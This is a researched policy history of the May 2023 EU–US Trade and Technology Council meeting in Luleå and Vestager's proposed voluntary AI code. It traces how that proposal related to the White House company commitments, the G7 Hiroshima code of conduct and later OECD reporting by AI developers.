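# The EU–US Trade and Technology Council meeting in Luleå, May 2023: generative AI and the voluntary code of conduct

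## The Trade and Technology Council and AI policy in May 2023

The senior US and European Commission politicians who chair the EU–US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) met in Luleå, northern Sweden, on 30 and 31 May 2023 for its fourth ministerial meeting. The TTC is a forum in which the United States and the Commission, the EU's executive body, coordinate trade and technology policy. Generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content, dominated the technology talks. Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, announced a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies at the meeting. At the time, the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and the US had no general AI law.

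### A forum without binding force

President Joe Biden and the EU's leaders set up the TTC at a summit in Brussels on 15 June 2021. The largest earlier transatlantic trade project, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, was a proposed trade agreement that had failed for lack of political support on both sides. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) described low levels of cooperation and several sources of tension before Biden took office. According to CSIS's *The Fifth Ministerial of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the founders intended the TTC to repair the relationship, not to replace the trade agreement.

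In the White House's *Joint Statement—U.S.-European Union Summit Statement* (2021), the leaders said they wanted more trade and investment, fewer new technical barriers, compatible standards for new technology, and regulatory cooperation leading "where possible" to convergence. This would be "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either side, so officials could look for common rules, but neither side had to change a law at the other's request.

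Five politicians chair the TTC: the US Secretary of State, Secretary of Commerce and Trade Representative, and the European commissioners for competition and trade. Under them are ten working groups of officials, on subjects from export controls to small firms' use of digital tools. The European Commission's *Digital in the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* explains that these groups turn political decisions into specific deliverables and report back to the politicians. AI falls mainly to the group on technology standards. A second group, on the misuse of technology, took on social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) and some projects on trustworthy AI, under the tasks set out in the White House's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (2021). *Strengthening US–EU cooperation on trade and technology* (Schneider-Petsinger, 2022) points out that the founders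 kept the most contentious disputes out of the forum's scope.

Texts issued by a TTC ministerial are not binding, and the officials who meet there cannot make law. Congress has no formal role in approving TTC outcomes, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024) raises the question of how durable or enforceable an outcome can be if Congress never enacts it. The Commission proposes EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, in which the member governments sit, must adopt them. For example, contacts made through the TTC helped the two sides coordinate export controls quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine, but the member states negotiated and decided the EU's sanctions in a separate body, according to Jeanmaire's *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* (2023).

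Jeanmaire treats this as a trade-off in which a forum that cannot bind its members can take up new issues fast and negotiate with little friction, but its decisions reach less far. Those decisions may also not last. The TTC held six ministerial meetings between 2021 and April 2024. By March 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, the Polish research institute PISM thought the council had already partly ceased to operate, since a meeting due around the turn of the year had not taken place.

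### Who came to Luleå

Antony Blinken (State), Gina Raimondo (Commerce) and Katherine Tai (Trade Representative) represented the United States. Vestager and Valdis Dombrovskis, the trade commissioner, co-chaired for the EU. Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, also took part. He had chosen not to attend the previous ministerial, in December 2022, because the organisers had left too little time to discuss the dispute over the Inflation Reduction Act, an American law with subsidies for electric cars made in the US. Sweden hosted because it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU.

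AI was one of many items on the agenda. In the joint statement, which the White House (2023) published on 31 May, the two sides announced an early warning system for semiconductor shortages and a channel for preventing subsidy races between their chip industries. They promised to consult each other before imposing export controls on sensitive items, and they continued a dialogue on clean energy subsidies begun in March. They disagreed more over China. Washington wanted tougher language than the Europeans would accept, and Bermingham reported in *US and EU officials developing guidelines for AI and other new tech* that EU negotiators had watered down the draft until the final text named China only twice.

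### Two versions of a risk-based approach

The EU and US agreed at their first ministerial meeting, in Pittsburgh in September 2021, that AI regulation should be proportionate to the risks of different uses. They repeated their commitment to a "risk-based approach" in Luleå. The term means setting duties or safeguards according to how much harm a use of AI could do, but it does not specify who sets them or whether companies must follow them.

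The EU was writing its version into binding law. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Council of the EU had adopted its position on 6 December 2022, the day after the previous TTC ministerial. The draft sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none (Csernatoni, 2023, *Towards Strengthening the Transatlantic Tech Diplomacy*). Social scoring would be classed as an unacceptable risk and banned. High-risk uses would carry heavy duties, makers of chatbots and deepfakes would have to disclose the use of AI, and most other uses would face no restrictions.

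Parliament was still settling its own position when the ministers met. On 11 May two of its committees backed a text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, members had added duties for providers of foundation models, the large general models that other developers adapt to many tasks. Providers would have to assess and reduce risks and register their models in an EU database. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that content came from AI, design the models so that they do not produce illegal material, and publish summaries of the copyrighted data used to train them. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

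The European Parliament's vote only opened negotiations with the Council and the Commission. Gibson Dunn's *European Parliament Adopts Its Negotiating Position on the EU AI Act* (2023) predicted that the act would apply in late 2025 at the earliest. So in Luleå the Europeans could describe the law in some detail, but no company would have to obey it for more than two years.

The American position is harder to summarise because it was spread across federal agencies. Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, a comparison from April 2023, describes agencies adapting their existing powers to cover AI, at a time when many people did not expect Congress to pass a comprehensive law. A 2019 executive order had led to a requirement that agencies draw up plans for regulating AI in their fields. Stanford researchers found that by December 2022 only five of 41 major agencies had produced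 a plan, and only the health department's was thorough. The White House had also issued a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, with five principles for protecting people from harm by automated systems, but agencies are not required to follow it. The administration also talked to the companies directly, and on 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

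The most developed American instrument was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency in Raimondo's department, released on 26 January 2023. Congress had told the institute to write it. NIST (2023) describes it as guidance for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework has four functions. An organisation *governs* by deciding who is responsible for AI risk and under what policies. It *maps* the setting where a system will work and what could go wrong there, *measures* those risks by testing and analysis, and *manages* them by choosing which to deal with first and how. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* lists validity, safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness among the traits the resulting system should have.

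Csernatoni notes that the American framework covers any AI system, whereas the AI Act reserves its main duties for high-risk ones. The framework is therefore broader in scope, but much weaker because it is voluntary. Even so, many companies adapted the same institute's voluntary cybersecurity framework of 2014, though usually only in part.

The draft AI Act listed hiring as a high-risk use. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have to meet standards for data quality, accuracy, robustness and non-discrimination, keep technical documentation and records, run a risk management system and provide for human oversight. Before the sale, it would have to assess and document that the product meets these requirements, and then enter it in a public EU database. The Commission proposed penalties of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Parliament wanted to narrow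 the high-risk category a little, so that a listed system would qualify only if it posed a "significant risk" to someone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

In the United States, federal law allowed the same company to sell the same software without taking any of those steps. The most relevant federal rule, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids discrimination at work and applied to the employer. On 18 May 2023, less than two weeks before Luleå, the EEOC (2023), the federal agency that enforces equal employment law, released a document on how Title VII applies to automated selection tools. It deals with "adverse impact", which arises when a seemingly neutral tool screens out members of a protected group at a much higher rate than others. Littler's *EEOC Issues Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* adds that the guidance is non-binding and covers promotion and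 firing as well as hiring. The developer could also use the NIST framework, but did not have to.

Both systems treat hiring software as risky, but the EU would require the seller to show how the tool works before it ranks anyone, while in the US the employer is responsible for a discriminatory result afterwards. The Brookings comparison found a similar pattern across the field, with almost identical principles but mostly different rules. According to *US, EU approaches to AI converge in principle* (Brice, 2023), some American and European officials told an audience in April 2023 that the two sides were converging in principle but not yet in practice, and that the US might remain limited to voluntary, sector-by-sector approaches.

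### What ChatGPT had changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Joint Roadmap, the TTC's plan for common terms and measurement tools for trustworthy AI, is dated the next day. At the December ministerial, the EU and US published a joint study on AI and the workforce. According to Csernatoni, they had ChatGPT define AI in the study and list its good and bad effects on jobs.

The new systems created a difficulty for the AI Act, which was designed around particular uses of AI, because a general-purpose model has no single use. The Brookings comparison gives the example of a European developer that fine-tunes an American company's large language model, which it can access only over the internet, to assess job applicants' cover letters. The result is a high-risk system, and the European developer must ensure that it complies with the Act. But the developer may find it very hard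 to guarantee that the system is robust or explainable, because the underlying model belongs to another company in a country with different rules.

The EU and the US already disagreed about who should carry the burden in such a case. The Council's version of the act had postponed specific rules for general-purpose AI until after a public consultation and an impact assessment. The US administration had warned that risk management duties for providers of such systems could prove "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", and Csernatoni observes that the leading providers were large American companies. Jeanmaire, writing in January 2023, thought that after ChatGPT the Commission was unlikely to leave these systems unregulated. Parliament's May amendments went against the American position by placing duties on the providers of the models themselves. The Brookings comparison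 found no strong evidence that the US planned anything similar.

Public alarm about AI grew in the same months and extended well beyond hiring or copyright. On 30 May, the day the Luleå meeting opened, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. No leader of Meta signed. A day later, the ministers wrote about rights, safety and democratic values in the AI section of their own statement but did not mention extinction.

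The EU and US pursued AI policy on two tracks in Luleå. The first was expert work under the Joint Roadmap, to which they added a "special emphasis" on generative AI to complement the Hiroshima Process that the G7 had begun that month. This work moved slowly. Six months after the Roadmap's date, the experts had produced a list of 65 key terms and a map of each side's work on standards. The second track was political and much more urgent. Blinken and Vestager took part in a panel on large AI models with people from industry, universities and civil society, where the two sides called for a faster global approach, according to the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology council* (2023). Vestager wanted a draft of the voluntary code within weeks.

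## The talks on generative AI and the proposal for a voluntary code

Vestager announced the proposed joint code on 31 May 2023 during a panel discussion on large AI models. The Commission and the Swedish presidency had organised the panel alongside the ministers' meeting, and six people from companies, research and civil society took part. *Fourth EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council Ministerial Stakeholder Event Report* (Ford, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what they asked for. Ford wrote it for the Trade and Technology Dialogue, an EU-funded consortium that helped run the event.

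### The panel on large AI models

The moderator, Andrea Renda of the Brussels think tank CEPS, framed the discussion with three questions: what are the strengths, limits, opportunities and risks of generative AI; what can policymakers and industry do about them; and how can the EU and the US lead in generative AI in line with their shared values?

Vestager spoke first and described the code as a set of voluntary standards for businesses that would guide them before any country had passed a law. Raimondo then spoke of the "breakneck pace" of innovation. She wanted the TTC to bring in companies from both sides to work out what could reduce the risks straight away without stifling innovation, and said its work would eventually feed into the G7's.

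Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made the most specific request. He said that AI was progressing fast and that people measured it poorly. He asked the EU and the US to first jointly fund the development of standards and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it can fail) through industry, civil society and universities. Later they should adopt a common set of these as the "raw material" for rules. The order makes sense because a government can hardly enforce a safety requirement until people agree on how to test for safety. Amodei also said the EU and the US should work together because AI was creating new sources of power just as the threat from autocracies was growing again.

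Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, agreed that measurement needed work. But she reminded the ministers that while generative AI was getting the headlines, other kinds of AI were already affecting people's rights, freedoms and opportunities. Software that ranks job applicants is an example. She wanted audits of AI systems to be rigorous, comprehensive and free of capture, meaning that the audited companies could not steer the result. She also asked the TTC to expand the joint tracking of risks and harmful incidents called for in the Joint Roadmap. She wanted civil society to be more involved because, she said, a self-selected group of people at ease with the technology tended to dominate AI governance. Her warning about capture also applies to Amodei's plan, since AI companies would help develop the tests for their own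 products.

Gemma Galdon-Clavell, founder of the consultancy Eticas, argued for algorithmic audits, in which auditors examine a system to understand, quantify and reduce the harm it does. She compared audits with seatbelts, which spread through cooperation between carmakers and regulators. She said companies should see a regulator's demand for safety as an attempt to protect people, not as an attack on their industry. She added that audits alone would never be enough and that other safety measures were also needed.

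Daniel Gillblad, co-director of AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, complained that talk of long-term and existential risks had distracted people from the harm that AI was already doing. Ford writes that Gillblad was echoing both Reeve Givens and Amodei. This fits Reeve Givens but is an odd description of Amodei, who had signed the previous day's statement on the risk of extinction. As a remedy, Gillblad called for sharing data, models and benchmarks "as a complement to joint regulation" in a statement that AI Sweden (2023) published the same day. His proposal is hard to reconcile with Amodei's worry about autocracies, because they can also use openly published models, but Ford records no debate on the point.

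Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German AI developer Aleph Alpha, was the only speaker to complain about regulation itself. He said that uncertainty about the rules had already slowed development in the EU, and he wanted legislators to regulate only where necessary. He also asked for rules that would help European companies compete with larger rivals, which had advantages in software, chips and capital. Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, put more weight on coordination and said it would be good news for the world if the EU, the US, the other G7 members, India and Indonesia regulated uses of AI together. Both positions fit the speakers' businesses, because a company that sells everywhere gains from having one set of rules, while a smaller European company has more reason to worry about how burdensome the rules are.

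None of the six asked for a voluntary code, at least in Ford's summary, but several wanted measures that such a code could have included, especially audits and common tests.

It is unclear whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was in Luleå. AFP's *EU, US prepare common code of conduct on artificial intelligence* (2023), filed from Stockholm, reports that he took part in the TTC's talks. But Ford names twelve outside speakers at the day's two panels, one on AI and one on green trade, and Altman is not among them. AI Sweden's list of the organisations on the AI panel matches Ford's and does not include OpenAI. So Altman was almost certainly not on the AI panel. He may have joined another conversation that day, though AP's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) discusses his views on regulation without placing him at the meeting.

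### A two-page note over lunch

Mark Scott, then Politico's chief technology correspondent, covered the meeting from Luleå and spoke to Vestager at the end of it. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*, he said the Commission had written a two-page briefing note on the code on its own, and Vestager handed it to Raimondo over lunch. Until a few months earlier, Scott said, the TTC's discussions of AI had been technical and few people outside had paid attention. After ChatGPT, he said, the politicians wanted to do something about generative AI, "or to be seen to be doing something", and they added the code to the agenda at the last minute.

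The note would have been a starting point at best. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #114* (2023) reports that the code was to set basic, non-binding principles on transparency and risk assessment. *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (Blenkinsop, 2023) reports that Vestager named two ideas that were more concrete in a tweet after the press conference. These were watermarking, which builds a signal into AI-generated text or images so that software can later recognise them, and external audits, in which someone outside the company checks the system.

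These ideas were close to the duties for foundation models and generative AI that the European Parliament's committees had added to the draft AI Act earlier that month. A company that followed such a code would therefore have done some of what the EU expected to require later. This helps explain why Scott called the proposal "European-centric" and wondered whether the Commerce Department and the White House would agree to it.

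Watermarking and audits would also have raised different problems for the code's drafters. A company can keep a promise to watermark its output without outside help, but the watermark is only useful if others can detect it. An external audit needs a standard to check the system against, and Amodei had just told the ministers that AI was poorly measured. The drafters would also have had to specify who would choose and pay the auditor, or they would have risked the capture that Reeve Givens warned about.

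### What Vestager, Blinken and Raimondo promised

Before the meeting, Vestager told reporters that the AI Act would take effect in two and a half to three years "in the best of cases", which she called "obviously way too late". At the closing press conference, she said of the voluntary code, "Within the next weeks we will advance a draft," and hoped that a final proposal for industry to sign would follow "very, very soon". According to NY1's *U.S., EU working to develop voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), she planned to consult the AI industry and independent experts on the draft.

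Blinken sounded as urgent as Vestager but promised less. He spoke of "the fierce urgency of now" and said that the TTC had "an important role to play in helping establish voluntary codes of conduct", which would be open to all like-minded countries. He used the plural and gave no date. In the remarks that NY1, AP and AFP quoted, he also did not say that American officials would help write a draft within weeks. He did support the idea, and during the panel he had referred back to Vestager's code and stressed the importance of "minding the gap" until governments could legislate. But a listener could take his words at the press conference as support for voluntary codes in general, whereas Vestager had committed herself to one code with a deadline.

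Raimondo said that American and European interests on AI were aligned and that she had "no doubt" the meeting would produce "concrete outcomes around responsible safeguards for artificial intelligence". NY1 does not quote her on the code itself, although Vestager had given Raimondo's department the note.

The list of countries to be invited changed during the day. On the panel, Vestager mentioned India and Indonesia. At the press conference, she hoped for "the broadest possible circle" and named Canada, the UK, Japan and India. Scott understood that the code would go to the G7 in the autumn, in which case Canada, the UK and Japan would have seen it anyway as members. Including India and Indonesia would have extended the code beyond the G7, but it would also have given the drafters more governments to satisfy in a very short time. AFP linked the search for partners to Western governments'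 fear that China could set global standards by exporting its AI to other authoritarian countries.

### Missing from the agreed texts

The joint statement the two sides published the same day does not mention the code. The only code in the White House's text of the statement is the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, cited as a model for online platforms in Africa, Latin America and the countries neighbouring the EU.

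The American fact sheet, USTR's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Deepens Transatlantic Ties* (2023), also omits the code. It lists 18 results of the meeting, down to the extension of an agreement on drug manufacturing to veterinary medicines. The entry on AI covers only the Joint Roadmap's expert groups, generative AI and the G7. The omission suggests that the US government did not regard the code as something it had agreed to in Luleå.

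Timing may partly explain why the joint statement does not say that the two sides would draft a code together. Officials negotiate such statements over weeks, and Inquirer's *EU, US to weigh China, AI, trade strains at high-level Sweden talks* (2023) reports that a 24-page draft already existed when the ministers arrived. That draft named China only twice, as did the final version, so the negotiators seem to have settled their hardest argument, over China, beforehand. A note handed over at lunch on the last day came too late for a text negotiated this way. The ministers could still have added a sentence about drafting a code, but they did not. This fits Scott's account, in which the Americans had received a European proposal and had not yet decided what they thought of it.

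Inquirer reported on 30 May that the draft also covered cooperation on "minimum standards" for generative AI algorithms such as ChatGPT. The published statement does not contain that phrase. In it, the two sides add "special emphasis" on generative AI to the Roadmap and work towards an understanding of the challenges the technology poses. The difference is considerable, because a minimum standard is a level that a system has to reach, even if companies adopt it voluntarily, while the emphasis only affects what experts study. The negotiators may have weakened the passage, as they had the one on China, or "minimum standards" may have been a journalist's paraphrase of something vaguer. Inquirer does not quote the passage, so its report is weak evidence that the negotiators softened it.

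### Divisions in Washington and Brussels

The American side had not settled its view of AI regulation. Bloomberg reported that week, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the White House and the Commerce Department favoured an approach similar to the EU's AI Act, while the State Department was hesitant about anything so strict. Kliment's *Regulate AI, but how?* likewise describes the administration as reportedly "divided" at the meeting over how strictly to police AI.

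On this account, Vestager gave her note to the more sympathetic department, but Blinken, who headed the more reluctant one, spoke up for voluntary codes at the press conference. These facts are compatible because the reported dispute was about strict regulation, and an official who opposes a law like the AI Act can still accept a code that companies are free to ignore. A voluntary code may even have been the only measure both sides could support, provided that it did not commit the US to a law later.

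In the same week, Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, was promoting a separate Commission plan, the AI Pact, under which companies would voluntarily start following the AI Act's rules before these became binding. According to Digital Watch, he had already discussed it with Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, with Amodei, and with the EU's digital ministers. The Pact would take its content from the AI Act and was for companies that would have to obey it, while Vestager's code would be negotiated with the Americans and was for countries that had no such law.

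In an interview with the French-language channel TV5Monde on 3 June, Breton said that the joint code was for countries that were "lagging behind", including the United States, and that they should begin by settling basic principles, as the EU had done with those underlying the AI Act. Vestager had presented the code as a joint project between partners. Breton's description of it as a way for the Americans to catch up probably made it harder for Raimondo to defend in Washington.

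Two days later Věra Jourová, the commissioner for values and transparency, proposed a third voluntary measure. She wanted the companies that had signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and TikTok, to label AI-generated content. Google could thus expect requests from three members of the Commission within about a week. At least two of these, Vestager's watermarks and Jourová's labels, were meant to identify the output of generative AI. The measures were compatible, but the same companies had to divide their attention among them, and a European developer like Andrulis, who already found the rules uncertain, now had several more texts to follow.

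### The case for a stopgap and the doubts about it

Vestager's main argument was that generative AI was developing "by the month", too fast to wait for the AI Act. A voluntary code needs no vote in Parliament or Congress, and because a handful of companies led the field, a few signatures would have covered much of it. She also argued that citizens needed to see "that democracies can deliver", both through legislation and in the time before it takes effect.

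There was some precedent for companies going beyond what the law required. Scott recalled that after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, the big platforms extended some of its protections to Americans. The US administration encouraged this, but no American law required it. Digital Watch wrote that an intermediate step like the joint code should have come before the GDPR. The GDPR precedent is only partly reassuring, because the companies already had to build these protections for Europe and could offer them elsewhere relatively cheaply, while in 2023 no binding AI law yet forced them to build anything.

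In the industry's first reaction, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology firms, welcomed the "heightened, pointed transatlantic engagement" on AI, AFP reported. In the same statement, it repeated its opposition to any EU fees or actions against foreign tech companies. Welcoming talks between the EU and US did not commit the association to accepting an outside auditor.

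Scott doubted that the two sides could agree on a code "beyond platitudes". Most of the leading developers were American, so the US had a commercial interest in keeping the rules light, and many American officials suspected that European tech rules were protectionist. Europe had few such companies and found it easier to regulate. The two sides could have written a code of general principles quickly, since they already agreed on those. Specific rules were harder to agree on, such as who must allow an audit and what happens if a model fails it.

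The code was also a different kind of stopgap on each side of the Atlantic. In Europe, it would last until the AI Act took over, and the coming law would give companies a reason to follow it. In the US, Scott expected no AI law before 2024 at the earliest, and a comprehensive one might never come. The code might therefore have become the lasting arrangement there, with no law to back it if a company lost interest. A weak text would have been a bigger problem for the Americans, who might have had to rely on it for years.

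Each side had picked officials to negotiate the details. According to Scott, they had less than six months to turn a two-page document with "no detail to it" into something they could present to the G7.

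## The G7 Hiroshima Process and what became of the code

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part, started the Hiroshima Process at their summit in Japan on 19 May 2023, twelve days before Vestager announced the joint code. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the leaders on the need to "immediately take stock of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI". They told ministers to set up a working group and hold discussions by the end of the year on topics such as governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation. They did not yet ask for a code of conduct.

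The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023) linked the EU and US work to the G7's, as Raimondo had done on the panel in Luleå. The law firm Covington reported that the finished joint code would go to the G7 leaders as a transatlantic proposal, and that companies would then be encouraged to sign it.

### No published draft

Neither the Commission nor the US government appears ever to have published a draft of the joint code. Officials may have exchanged drafts privately, but the Commission did not mention any when it later described its work. In a press release of 30 October 2023, *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles*, the Commission wrote that it had worked with G7 partners since "first announcing its intention to work on a Code of Conduct" in Luleå. This description is more modest than Vestager's at the time, and it presents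 the announcement as the Commission's own rather than a joint one.

The Americans meanwhile wrote their own text. By 12 July, Japan was asking the other G7 countries what kind of framework they wanted for generative AI. Table.Media's *International rules for AI* (2023) reported that day, citing information from Brussels, that the White House had found the process too slow and was pursuing its own initiative.

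### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to eight voluntary commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full. The companies would have staff and outsiders "red-team" new models, which means deliberately attacking them to find out how they can fail or do harm. They would share information about risks, protect their unreleased model weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model), and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised watermarks or similar signals in AI-generated sound and images, public reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

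The promises about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any already released, so they did not cover GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Vestager had likewise argued for the joint code as a bridge to legislation. The Americans thus had a stopgap signed by seven companies less than eight weeks after Luleå. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

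The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists 20 governments that the administration said it had consulted. They include the other six G7 countries and India, but not the EU's institutions. The administration wanted the commitments to support the Hiroshima Process, Britain's planned AI safety summit, and India's work as chair of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum. It did not mention the TTC.

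Three days later, on 24 July according to Akin's *Secretaries Blinken and Raimondo Call for Multilateral Cooperation on Addressing AI* (2023), Blinken and Raimondo, to whom Vestager had made her case in Luleå, published *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly*. They wrote that the US would work through the Hiroshima Process "to expand and internationalise these commitments", meaning the ones the companies had just made. They thought G7 action could inform an international code of conduct, but named the TTC only as a forum for aligning domestic approaches and did not mention the code proposed there. By then the US planned to take an American text directly to the G7.

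### From eight commitments to eleven actions

The G7's digital ministers met online on 7 September and promised to write a code for developers of advanced AI. They also published ten draft principles, which the G7 (2023) said could form the basis of the code. Eight of these correspond to the eight White House commitments, in a different order and with some changes. The other two cover risk management policies and technical standards. The ministers said they would keep considering copyright and data protection.

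The draft had eleven principles by the time the Commission consulted the public on it, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*. The eleventh covers training data, personal data and intellectual property. It fits the European Parliament's concern with copyrighted training data, though the published texts do not show which government asked for it.

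The G7 leaders published the principles and the Hiroshima code on 30 October 2023, two days before the British summit. The table compares the eleven actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* with the White House commitments and the ideas that Vestager and the panel raised in Luleå.

| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 | Ideas raised in Luleå, May 2023 |
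|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release | Internal and external red-teaming | Risk assessment; external audits |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and misuse after release | Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | None |
| 3. Report publicly on capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Much the same | Transparency |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | Information sharing, without a general duty to report incidents | Joint tracking of incidents |
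| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | No separate commitment | Risk assessment, in part |
| 6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders | Much the same, for unreleased model weights | None |
| 7. Let users identify AI-generated content, where feasible | Watermarks or similar, for sound and images | Watermarking |
| 8. Prioritise research on risks and ways to reduce them | Research on societal risks | None |
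| 9. Prioritise AI for problems such as climate, health and education | Much the same | None |
| 10. Help develop and adopt international technical standards | Only as part of information sharing | Common standards and tests |
| 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | Privacy, in general terms | None |

The Hiroshima code also reuses some of the American wording. In both texts, the passage on hacking ends with a reminder that such capabilities "could also have useful defensive applications". Under both, companies are to guard unreleased weights as they would "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", and a watermark or similar signal should identify the model that made the content but need not identify the user.

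### What survived from Luleå

Risk assessment survived in the most detail. Under the first action, developers should test a system at several points, especially before release, and document the tests. The G7 listed the dangers to consider, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, control of critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves, discrimination, disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city". This goes well beyond the basic principles Vestager had sketched, and much of the list comes from the White House text.

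The G7 also kept watermarking. The companies in Washington had promised it only for sound and images, but the G7 extended it to AI-generated content in general. Developers need to act only "where technically feasible", however, and may use other techniques. They should also try to build tools that let users check whether a given system produced a piece of content.

The G7 asked developers to publish a report on every significant new release, with details of the safety evaluations, the system's limits and the red-teaming results. It did not ask for the summary of copyrighted training data that the European Parliament wanted. Under the eleventh action, it encouraged developers to adopt safeguards for copyrighted material, but let them decide which were appropriate.

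External audits fared worst, and the word "audit" does not appear in the Hiroshima code. Under the code, developers should instead combine internal testing with "independent external testing measures", and the G7 encouraged them to set up ways of assessing themselves. Outside testers look for flaws in a model, usually at the company's invitation, while auditors also check whether the company has met a standard. The G7 set no such standard and did not specify who picks the testers, what they may publish or what happens if a model does badly.

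The G7 also wrote that jurisdictions could implement the actions in their own ways. This let the EU continue with a binding law and the US with voluntary promises. It also helps explain how the governments agreed in five months without settling the transatlantic disagreement about who must follow the rules.

### How much credit Luleå deserves

The case for tracing the G7 code to Luleå rests mainly on timing and on the Commission's account. In May the G7 leaders asked only for discussions, and Vestager publicly promised a code for companies before the G7's ministers took up the idea. The G7 code arrived in the autumn, when Scott had expected the joint code, and it contained most of what Vestager had asked for. The Commission also took part in the talks throughout, because the EU participates in the G7.

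The code's text, however, suggests that it drew on the White House commitments, since all eight have a counterpart among its eleven actions. Blinken and Raimondo had announced in July that they would take these commitments to the G7. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes the code as building on the White House commitments, which Inflection had helped to launch. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, conclude more broadly that the code builds on existing policies across the G7's members.

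Vestager's note may have influenced the White House text, since she gave it to Raimondo seven weeks before the companies made their promises and both documents cover watermarking and outside scrutiny. But these ideas were already circulating in 2023, and neither side has described such a link. More likely, Luleå helped create the expectation of a code for companies, while the Americans supplied most of its content and Japan, as chair of the G7, provided the forum. The Hiroshima Process had begun before Luleå and would probably have produced some common text without it.

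The EU and US eventually settled on the Hiroshima code as the one to promote. In the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), issued after the April 2024 ministerial, they encouraged developers on both sides of the Atlantic to apply it further.

### Which companies report

Vestager had wanted a text that companies could sign. On 30 October 2023 the Commission said the first signatories would be announced soon, but Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) noted that no list was available yet. The G7 had also promised to develop ways to monitor what companies did, and this monitoring became the main means for a company to show that it followed the code.

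In March 2024 the G7 committed to building a monitoring system with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that does economic research and sets policy standards. According to Brookings, the OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had agreed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and the Japanese firms Fujitsu, NEC and SoftBank. Meta, which had joined the White House commitments, is not on the list.

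Nineteen organisations filed the first reports, which the OECD published in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the total for 2025 reached 25. Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026) lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Salesforce among those that reported, along with smaller firms such as Germany's KYP.ai. So several leading American developers took part after Trump had returned to office.

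The OECD launched a simpler second version on 28 May 2026, partly to attract small and medium-sized firms. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, which makes companies easier to compare. The companies the OECD named at the launch included Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (OECD, 2026). The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to its *Inside AI risk management*.

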